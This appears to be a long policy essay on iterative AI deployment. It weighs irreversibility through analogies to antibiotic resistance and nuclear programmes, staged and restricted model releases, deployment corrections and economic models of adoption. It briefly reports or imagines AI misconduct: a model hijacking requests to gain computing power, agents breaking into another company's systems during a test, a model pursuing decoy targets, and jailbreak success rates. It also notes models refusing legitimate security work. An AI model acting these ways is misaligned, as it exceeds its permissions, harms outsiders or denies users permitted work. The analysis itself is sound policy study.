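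Kasirzadeh adds to Ord's account by emphasizing how harms interact. One release might make power grids slightly easier to attack, and another might make people slightly less likely to believe official advice. Each adds little risk alone, but they are dangerous together, so a regulator who examines every release separately would miss most of the problem. The two accounts are otherwise compatible. Her scenario also has a decisive moment, the blackout, and the earlier harms act as risk factors for what follows it.

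Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt all the others. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads, but weaker evidence that societies fail to recover, since most recovered. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to identify the thresholds beyond which a society would collapse, or how to calculate the combined effect of many small risks, and she calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

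She also expects some local recoveries, so in her account resilience declines only if disruptions come faster than people can recover from them. Even reversible harms could then accumulate if AI spreads quickly, while rare permanent harms might never do so. The speed of adoption therefore matters to both sides, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow.

### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics have raised a later danger by working as intended. They kill susceptible bacteria and leave any resistant ones to multiply. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance when he accepted the Nobel Prize in 1945. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus samples resistant to penicillin at a London hospital rose from about 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948. Doctors had noticed the problem early and understood it correctly, but that did not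 restore penicillin's effectiveness against resistant bacteria.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if drugs had worked against every resistant infection, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had never happened. The lower figure better measures the effect of resistance itself. For 2050, the paper forecasts 1.91 million deaths by the first measure and 8.22 million by the second.

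Whether antibiotic resistance can be reversed depends on the drug and the bacterium. British doctors reduced their prescriptions of sulphonamides, an older group of antibiotics, by about 97 per cent during the 1990s, but Virve Enne and colleagues reported in 2001 that resistance among *E. coli* samples at a London hospital had risen from 40 to 46 per cent. In Finland, doctors prescribed less erythromycin and similar drugs, and Helena Seppälä and colleagues found that resistance in one group of streptococci fell from 16.5 per cent in 1992 to 8.6 per cent in 1996.

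Antibiotic resistance supports the claim that ordinary use of a technology can permanently leave people less able to deal with the next threat. It doesn't show that this leads to catastrophe, because nearly all deaths from resistance are from familiar infections. The closest link to catastrophe is the possibility of a resistant epidemic. In 1995 doctors in Madagascar found a strain of plague that resisted several of the standard drugs, though it did not spread widely. The history suggests that Fleming's successors should have used penicillin more sparingly, not that they should have withheld it, since it has saved an enormous number of lives.

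### Civilian nuclear programmes

Civilian nuclear technology is more directly connected to catastrophe. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Canada helped India build a research reactor called CIRUS, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use the reactor peacefully. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS, and described the explosion as peaceful.

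The suppliers learned from this. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. But they couldn't take back the plutonium or the knowledge Indian scientists had gained. The new rules also didn't stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the civilian uranium enrichment company URENCO. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

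These cases show that civilian programmes can aid weapons programmes, but scholars disagree about how much they have done so overall. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded in 2009 that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb, especially if they later faced a security threat. Matthew Kroenig put more of the blame on sensitive assistance, such as help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

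In 2017 Nicholas Miller argued that the link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons was overstated. He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepted that these programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argued that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

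The disagreement is partly about what to count. Fuhrmann studied agreements to cooperate, including those for research reactors like CIRUS, while Miller studied energy programmes. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today and about 30 generate nuclear power, so a few unusual cases can change the statistics considerably. India built a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own in the 1980s, which suggests that Canadian help sped up India's first bomb but may not have been essential.

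Even on Miller's account, technical help made weapons easier to build. Political pressure and the fear of detection offset the danger, but both work only if other countries can see what a programme is doing and respond. Applying this case to AI therefore raises the question of whether anyone could monitor and pressure the people who receive a released capability.

### Whether the argument proves too much

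Defenders can reply that almost every important technology raised some later risk. Printing presses spread religious propaganda and manuals for hunting witches. Electricity made cities dependent on power grids, and without it nobody could build a dangerous AI system. Germany used Fritz Haber's method for making ammonia to produce explosives during the First World War, though fertiliser made from that ammonia now helps to feed about half the world. If a permanent increase in later risk were enough to rule out a release, people should have rejected all of these technologies.

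The objection succeeds against a rule that forbids any increase in risk. Critics can answer that so strict a rule is unnecessary, and that a harm should count in proportion to how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. Printing has affected the chance of human extinction, if at all, through five centuries of other people's decisions, some of which made the world much safer. A government can deliberately turn separated plutonium into a bomb in far fewer steps.

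The size of the increase also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Printers in China and Korea were using movable type long before Gutenberg, so if he had kept his press secret, he would probably only have delayed printing in Europe. A short delay can still matter if people use it to prepare, but it is worth much less than permanent prevention.

Another question is whether defences grow as fast as the danger. After German troops first used chlorine gas on a large scale in April 1915, Allied soldiers had crude masks within weeks and much better ones the next year. Gas remained horrible but lost much of its military value. Antibiotics also kept ahead of resistance for a time, as companies introduced one new class after another between the 1940s and the 1960s. Companies have introduced very few since, while bacteria have continued to evolve. Defences can therefore keep up with a danger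 for decades and then fall behind.

A defender might object that these distinctions are clear only in hindsight. Haber could hardly have predicted what ammonia would do to the world. But people did foresee both harms in the historical cases. Fleming warned about resistance before most patients had taken penicillin, and in 1946 a committee advising the US government warned that developing peaceful atomic energy and developing bombs involved much of the same work. The defender can answer that experts also predict dangers that never arrive, such as those OpenAI initially feared from GPT-2. Accurate warnings in two famous cases don't show how far a developer should trust the next warning.

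The critics' reply saves their argument by making it depend on magnitudes. The argument still shows that the case for iterative deployment is invalid as its defenders usually state it, and that they need to add a condition. Alone, it cannot show which releases would meet that condition or that deployment makes people less safe on balance. Whether deployment makes people less safe depends on whether the risk that actual AI releases add outweighs the benefit of learning from them.

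## The view that release should depend on how reversible the harm is

A developer can seldom estimate how much a release will raise the risk of catastrophe, but it can usually tell in advance what it could take back. This allows an intermediate position, which keeps the main idea of iterative deployment, that people learn about AI by using it, but holds that developers should choose the form of each release based on whether anyone could undo the harm it might cause.

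Suppose there is a chance $p$ that a model has a dangerous ability that tests missed. Let $h$ be the damage it does before anyone can react, $r$ the further damage it does each month, and $T$ the number of months it stays available. The expected damage is

$$p(h + rT).$$

The form of release mainly affects $T$. Take invented values of $h = 10$ and $r = 1$. If the developer withdraws the model after two months, the damage in brackets is 12. If it has published the weights and people use copies for five years, the damage is 70. Publishing is nearly six times as harmful whatever $p$ is, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the comparison. (They still need $p$ to decide whether the extra safety is worth the benefits that a restriction gives up.)

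But if $h$ is 1,000, the totals are 1,002 and 1,060, and being able to withdraw the model hardly helps. If the damage happens all at once, a developer has to limit who gets the model in the first place.

### From internal use to published weights

Developers can put a model to use in at least five ways. The table runs from the easiest to recall to the hardest.

| Form of release | What the developer can withdraw | What it cannot withdraw |
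|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model, from its own staff and computers | Damage to outside systems, or a copy that a thief has taken |
| Trusted testers | Each organisation's access, by name | Whatever the testers have already learned or saved |
| Monitored online access for vetted customers | Accounts, features or the whole model | Saved outputs, and actions the model has completed |
| General online access | The same, but with less knowledge of who the users are | The same, across far more people, and the habits and products they have built around the model |
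| Published weights | Its own hosting and support, and future versions | Every copy that anyone has downloaded |

In every row, the developer can withdraw the model more easily than it can reverse the model's effects. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a user who gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling the account may contain the incident if the developer acts at once. If the user has already circulated the design, nobody can contain the incident, although new restrictions can still stop the next user from doing the same.

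Some control over a model is still possible after its weights are published. O'Brien and his co-authors, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that most large deployments run on computers owned by cloud companies. Those companies could detect and shut down a harmful deployment, even of an open-weight model. This would limit the scale of the harm, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a copy on their own hardware.

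Theft can move a model from the top of the table to the bottom overnight. The theft of one developer's model can also weaken another developer's control over its own. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, people use a leaked model to devise attacks that get past the filters on a stronger model, and the stronger model's developer has to take it offline. How recallable a model is therefore depends partly on what everyone else has released.

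### OpenAI's exceptions and the burden of proof

OpenAI's own case for iterative deployment includes much of this view. In 2025, OpenAI allowed exceptions for models with unacceptable risks: constrained environments, trusted users, or tools in place of the model. All of these keep the model under the company's control. For example, a company could sell a vaccine designed by an AI system without giving anyone access to the system, which might also be able to design a virus.

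OpenAI accepts that people should sometimes learn about a system under restriction, but it decides whether to restrict a model by comparing the risk with the benefit, and doesn't mention whether the harm could be reversed. Someone who holds the intermediate position would start with a restricted release whenever the harm might be permanent, and widen access as evidence of safety came in. OpenAI's wording also permits a company to start with a wide release and restrict it after discovering an unacceptable risk. That works for a hosted chatbot that gives bad advice, but it is too late to restrict a model once its weights have been published.

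This disagreement is about the burden of proof, which was Brundage's main concern in 2025. Nolan reported that Brundage feared a standard under which developers "just keep shipping" unless there is "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems.

Brundage's example was GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of the model and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration of the full one. It then published larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI's fears of misuse were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Brundage replied that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the delay probably prevented little harm, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never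 happens.

OpenAI could not have recalled any version of GPT-2 once it had published the weights. If criminals had found a serious use for the small version, the company could have held back the larger ones, but the small version would have remained in circulation. Releasing weights in stages is therefore safer than publishing them all at once, but much less safe than giving staged access to a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

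There is good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the less recallable form of release, because a developer that waits can still publish later but can't undo publication. This reason isn't decisive, since time lost to waiting can't be recovered either, as the history of drug approval shows. But a restricted release has a smaller downside than a full delay, because some people benefit from the model in the meantime.

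### What a developer has to prepare

O'Brien and colleagues worked out what it would take to restrict or withdraw a model after release. They expected tests beforehand to miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model meets malicious users and other systems, and some do not exist until people find ways to make a released model more capable, such as by connecting it to tools. They recommended that developers be able to make five kinds of correction:

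- block particular users, or admit only those on an approved list;
- limit how much people can use the model;
- filter its outputs or remove features;
- prohibit some uses, such as high-stakes applications;
- shut the model down.

A developer can combine these measures. In one scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on user requests, and users start running the model as an agent that works for long periods without help. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it months later after identifying the culprits.

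All of this requires developers to decide in advance which events would trigger a correction, monitor the model for them, and write down who may act. In another scenario, a security team concludes that a hack is interfering with users' requests to a model. The team doesn't know the cause and the chief executive is asleep, but the plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without waiting. The team learns only afterwards that the model itself was hijacking the requests to get more computing power. Developers also need contracts that allow them to interrupt the service, and customers in safety-critical work need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

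The fallbacks matter because people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on them. If a developer withdraws a model that thousands of companies use, their products may stop working, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries people could die. The developer also loses money and may lose its customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as more people adopt models for more sensitive work.

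A release that is easy to reverse in its first week may be very hard to reverse in its third year, even though the developer can still turn the system off in the same way. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give developers more time to find dangers while withdrawal is still easy.

### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The same week, Axios' *Scoop* (2026)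 reported that OpenAI was also preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

Anthropic restricted the model mainly to gain time. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, so attackers can do less with the same model if they get it a year after the defenders. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. It also said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for these abilities to be released to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

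A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) presented it as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The two announcements are compatible if Anthropic released the model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, in which case the safety of the general release depended on how well the blocking worked.

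On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and a more tightly controlled related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

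This episode shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model very quickly. It also supports the advice to prepare, because Anthropic could have restricted access more narrowly if it had been able to check its users' nationality. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so we can learn little from the episode about how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that people had relied on for a year.

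Anthropic has since widened access to the Mythos models. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that access would be extended through a programme that vets security teams, and on 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Vetted organisations get it as Mythos, and everybody else gets it as Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. One model can therefore appear in two rows of the table, with different rules for different abilities.

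OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to release the model widely but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Approved defenders would get those abilities later through Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers that OpenAI had announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidise access for groups such as local governments and community banks.

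Between them, the two companies have now used at least four of the five kinds of correction:

- Both keep approved lists of users and filter what other people can do.
- OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers risky, and its monitors automatically stop actions that Astra may not have had permission to take.
- Anthropic offers a security product that returns only certain outputs, such as a flaw or its fix, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This is close to OpenAI's idea of releasing a tool in place of the model.
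- Anthropic has shut down a model completely, although the government forced it to.

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced Mythos Preview and Astra, they did not mention requiring customers to keep a fallback, which O'Brien and colleagues had recommended for safety-critical work.

### The costs of withholding

A company that decides who may use a powerful model gains power over everyone who wants access. Axios described selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where an advantage used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure. The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so it sells in the same market where it decides whom to trust.

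Governments gain power too. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 returned, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. A French hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it in June because of a decision in Washington. Nobody could have taken away an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers, so the inability to withdraw published weights protects the people who depend on them even though it also makes those weights dangerous.

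Defenders of restriction can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI have widened access within months, and that someone outside the companies could choose the users. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of large cybersecurity project. Until that happens, the companies still decide which of their own customers get access.

Withholding a model also reduces what people can learn about it. Fifty organisations checking their own code will learn a lot about its skill with software, but very little about its effects on lonely teenagers or elections. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of misuse appear only after open release. Publishing test results helps somewhat. Anthropic released a 244-page account of Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But outsiders can't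 check such results without access to the model. For example, OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after decoy targets in 56 per cent of one set of tests, and that Astra never did. This is encouraging if it is right, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and chose to publish the results.

The best reply is that only independent researchers need access to do the checking. A developer could let outside evaluators study a model for months before a general release. This would answer much of the objection about evidence, though it would miss whatever only millions of ordinary users would discover.

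Restrictions also obstruct people trying to prevent harm. If a model's refusal keeps a defender from finding a flaw, an attacker may find it later. Many security workers found that leading models refused their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and to interrupt some work unrelated to security.

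Finally, withholding may cause the sudden jump that iterative deployment is supposed to prevent. OpenAI considers the world's gradual exposure to better models an advantage for safety. If developers kept their best systems private for three years, the public would then meet three years of progress at once. The restrictions of 2026 have been much shorter. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, and Anthropic told the public about the new abilities at the start. Institutions can prepare for a system they know about even if they can't use it, so the objection is stronger against secret internal use than against a restricted release.

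### Why restriction may not be enough

Critics of iterative deployment can object that a developer may lose control of events long before it withdraws the model. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them. Even internal use can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

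Filters also fail some of the time. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success against Astra would be

$$1 - 0.915^{30} \approx 0.93.$$

This overstates the danger, because one attacker's attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that look for misuse and a team that investigates it. But it shows why a developer can't rely on refusals alone when one successful attempt could do permanent harm.

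O'Brien and colleagues doubted whether their corrections would help with gradual effects on society, because these may never produce a clear incident that would trigger a response. If Kasirzadeh is right that small disruptions accumulate, a developer could have all the corrections it needs available and never see a reason to use them.

Supporters of the intermediate position can accept all this. They need only claim that restriction leaves people better able to respond to harm than a wider release would, not that restricted systems are harmless. If even a few trusted users could do unacceptable damage, then by the same reasoning the developer shouldn't release the model to them either. The developer would then have to decide whether internal use is safe enough, or whether to build the model at all.

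The benefit of restricting a model may also be short-lived. Two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model the size of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its version. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. A single careful developer can't prevent that, and it may lose customers by restricting its own model. How long the restriction helps depends on how quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up.

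A few months can still be valuable if people use them to repair what the next model could attack. According to Anthropic, what slows defenders now is checking flaws, reporting them to the people responsible and getting fixes written, rather than finding the flaws. The owners of the machines then have to install the fixes, which many had failed to do before the Slammer worm struck.

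## What formal models say about learning under irreversibility

Restricting a release gives people more time, but this helps little unless they learn or repair something while they wait. Economists have built several models of the choice between waiting and releasing. They reach different conclusions about AI, mostly because some assume that knowledge arrives as the years pass, while others assume that people gain it only by using the technology.

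### The value of keeping a choice open

These models build on work from 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France independently studied projects that nobody can undo, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that if a decision-maker expects to learn more, an option that keeps the choice open is worth more than one would estimate from its average payoff. The difference is called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

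Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. Flooding it this year brings an immediate gain of 2. By next year, people will know whether the dam's later effects are worth 10 or −8, and the odds are even. Flooding now is worth 2 + 1 = 3 on average, which looks like a good reason to go ahead. But a government that waits can flood the valley only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

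The government gives up a sure gain of 2 and avoids an even chance of being stuck with a loss of 8.

This advantage depends on two assumptions. If the government could drain and restore the valley for free, it should flood now, because it would collect the 2 and could still reverse a mistake. If it would learn nothing by waiting, it should also flood now, because it would face the same gamble next year without the early gain. Defenders of iterative deployment say that AI resembles a third case, in which the government can learn what the dam does only by flooding part of the valley.

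### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied option value to technologies such as generative AI. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the harm starts at an unknown date and from then on damages every sector still using the technology. Only some sectors can switch back. For example, schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

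In this model people learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that there will never be one. If the initial probability of a disaster is $\mu_0$, and a disaster that is going to happen arrives at a rate $\lambda$ per year, then after $t$ quiet years the probability has fallen to

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{1 - \mu_0 + \mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

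In a numerical example from the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will eventually happen, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. That chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected damage from being stuck with a harmful technology. Sectors that could do little damage therefore switch early, and the most dangerous ones switch last. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors would be unable to switch back, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should then take about 40 years. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as people become more confident that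 the technology is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best adoption path surprisingly takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year. They assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress also increases what people stand to lose. People also lose little from a short delay compared with the very large benefits still to come.

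These long periods depend heavily on how slowly people learn. If a disaster would take two years on average to appear instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in about 12 years in the slower-growth case. The model therefore supports gradual adoption more strongly than it supports any particular timetable.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may even adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI that produces disinformation, even though the harm to democracy is large. One remedy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until people know more, while allowing it elsewhere. This remedy supports staged release, but it separates uses by how much damage they could do. O'Brien and colleagues were more concerned with what a developer can take back.

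For a debate about iterative deployment, the model's weak point is its assumption that nobody learns anything by adopting the technology. People would find out about the danger just as quickly if no sector used it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. Their model can't test OpenAI's claim that deployment is a source of knowledge, but it shows what follows if that claim is wrong.

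### When knowledge requires use

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2025) makes the opposite assumption. Its model has two periods and a planner who wants the best outcome for society. In each period the planner chooses how widely people use AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full use brings a benefit $b$, but with probability $\mu$ AI is harmful and full use also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. Partial use scales both down.

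The planner learns about the harm only through use. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the level of first-period use, $x$. For example, 30 per cent use gives a 30 per cent chance of discovery. There are no false alarms. Second-period gains and losses count for a fraction $\delta$ of first-period ones.

Take $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if $\mu$ is below 0.25, the value at which expected damage equals the benefit.

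Suppose first that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption reveals the truth for certain, so the planner continues in the second period only if AI is safe. The expected value is

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b = 1.9 - 4.9\mu,$$

which is positive as long as

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b} = \frac{1.9}{4.9} \approx 0.39.$$

At $\mu = 0.35$ the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but gains 0.585 from knowing what to do in the second. That loss is worth accepting because the planner can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Partial adoption is never best in this case. If AI is worth trying at all, it is worth trying on everyone, which teaches the most.

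Now suppose that nobody who adopts AI in the first period can give it up. If the planner starts with a share $x$ and expands to everyone unless harm appears, the expected value is

$$(x+\delta)(b-\mu d) + \delta\mu(d-b)\,x(1-x).$$

The last part is the value of the warning. A warning comes with probability $x$, but it protects only the share $1-x$ that hasn't yet adopted. It is therefore worth most when half the population has adopted. If nobody has, the planner learns nothing, and if everybody has, the lesson comes too late. The best starting share is

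$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-\mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)},$$

or full adoption if this is above 1. With these numbers, the planner should adopt fully only if $\mu$ is below about 0.15. Above about 0.29 the planner should not start at all.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if people can withdraw | Best first-period use if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
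| 28% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

If no information were coming, the planner would adopt AI fully at 20 per cent and stay out at 28 per cent. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to slow down in the first case and to start in the second, so irreversibility doesn't always favour caution when use is the only source of knowledge. As the danger rises past the upper limit, the best start drops from about 41 per cent straight to zero rather than shrinking gradually, because a tiny trial would teach too little to be worth the losses.

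Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft don't follow from his payoffs. A minus sign in the denominator of the reversible limit raises it from 0.39 to 0.61, even though full adoption already loses 0.55 on average at $\mu = 0.5$. The draft's formula for partial adoption gives 94 per cent instead of 69 at $\mu = 0.20$. Correcting these errors leaves his qualitative conclusions intact but noticeably narrows the case for early adoption.

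Gans also compares use with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers may discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. With the same numbers, in the irreversible case at $\mu = 0.20$, if research during the first period would uncover a real harm half the time, waiting is worth 0.45 and full adoption 0.38, so the best first-period use falls from 69 per cent to zero. Waiting is better whenever research has more than about a 37 per cent chance of finding the harm. Two planners could therefore agree about the danger, the benefits and the irreversibility, but disagree about release because one trusts laboratory tests more.

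*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the article it published, claims that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head". This is right about AI that people can withdraw, but too strong for the irreversible case, where a planner at 20 per cent should still hold back almost a third of adoption.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepted that AI's consequences may be hard to reverse, and recommended small-scale experiments over a pause, while people can still limit the damage. His model assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who have adopted AI, which often understates what small experiments can reveal. If a medical chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 100,000 users should produce about ten cases, even if those users are a tiny share of the population.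 The assumption better fits harms that may appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as effects on elections or on what students bother to learn.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether an AI system can be released straight to the public or must first go through a controlled test. After the test, the regulator either approves the system or withdraws it. They argue that taxing AI in proportion to its expected harm wouldn't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

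### A speed limit for scaling

People probably learn in both ways. A company discovers some faults when customers use its product, while others take time to appear however many customers there are. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, the information available depends on how far a company has scaled up a technology and how much time has passed. Scale and time can interact, since a side effect may show only if many people have used the product for long enough. The company can stop scaling up but can't scale back down.

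The company's interests differ from society's. It may capture more of the gains if the technology is good, or suffer less of the harm if the technology is bad, so it is more willing to take risks. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy best protects society when the regulator is unsure what the company knows and exactly what it wants.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns. For example, a regulator might let a company sell a diagnostic system to 5 per cent of hospitals this year, then raise the limit to 20 per cent next year unless early reports are bad. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with the information it has.

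Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. They then prove that a capped company with private knowledge never leaves society worse off than this on average. When a company that likes to gamble goes slower than the cap allows, it has usually seen bad news or expects useful news soon. Going slower then helps society too, because the technology can't be scaled back.

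The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A company may grow quickly, hoping the regulator will give in once the technology is widespread. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a different policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the worst-case guarantee.

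These results support a middle course between a pause and unrestricted release, but they don't determine how low the cap should be. To set it, the regulator needs a view of the benefits and harms, and must be able to measure scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave these questions to democratic debate. They also think that, in hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. That judgement fits their model, in which the cap should rise as good news comes in. It is less convincing if the harms take years to appear.

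A cap is also easiest to apply to a hosted system, because a company that publishes a model's weights effectively moves to the top of the scale in one step.

### Mistakes that a learner cannot repair

Computer scientists who study machine learning have found a similar limit on trial and error. Suppose a learner must choose between two doors, one leading to a comfortable room and the other to a prison, with no way back from either. If it has no clue which is which, experimenting can't help, because its first choice is permanent. If each door is equally likely to lead to the prison, even the cleverest learner will end up there half the time.

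Many learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best strategy in the long run. These guarantees usually depend on the assumption that the learner can recover from its mistakes, which lets it try everything. Without that assumption, the learner needs a source of knowledge besides its own failures.

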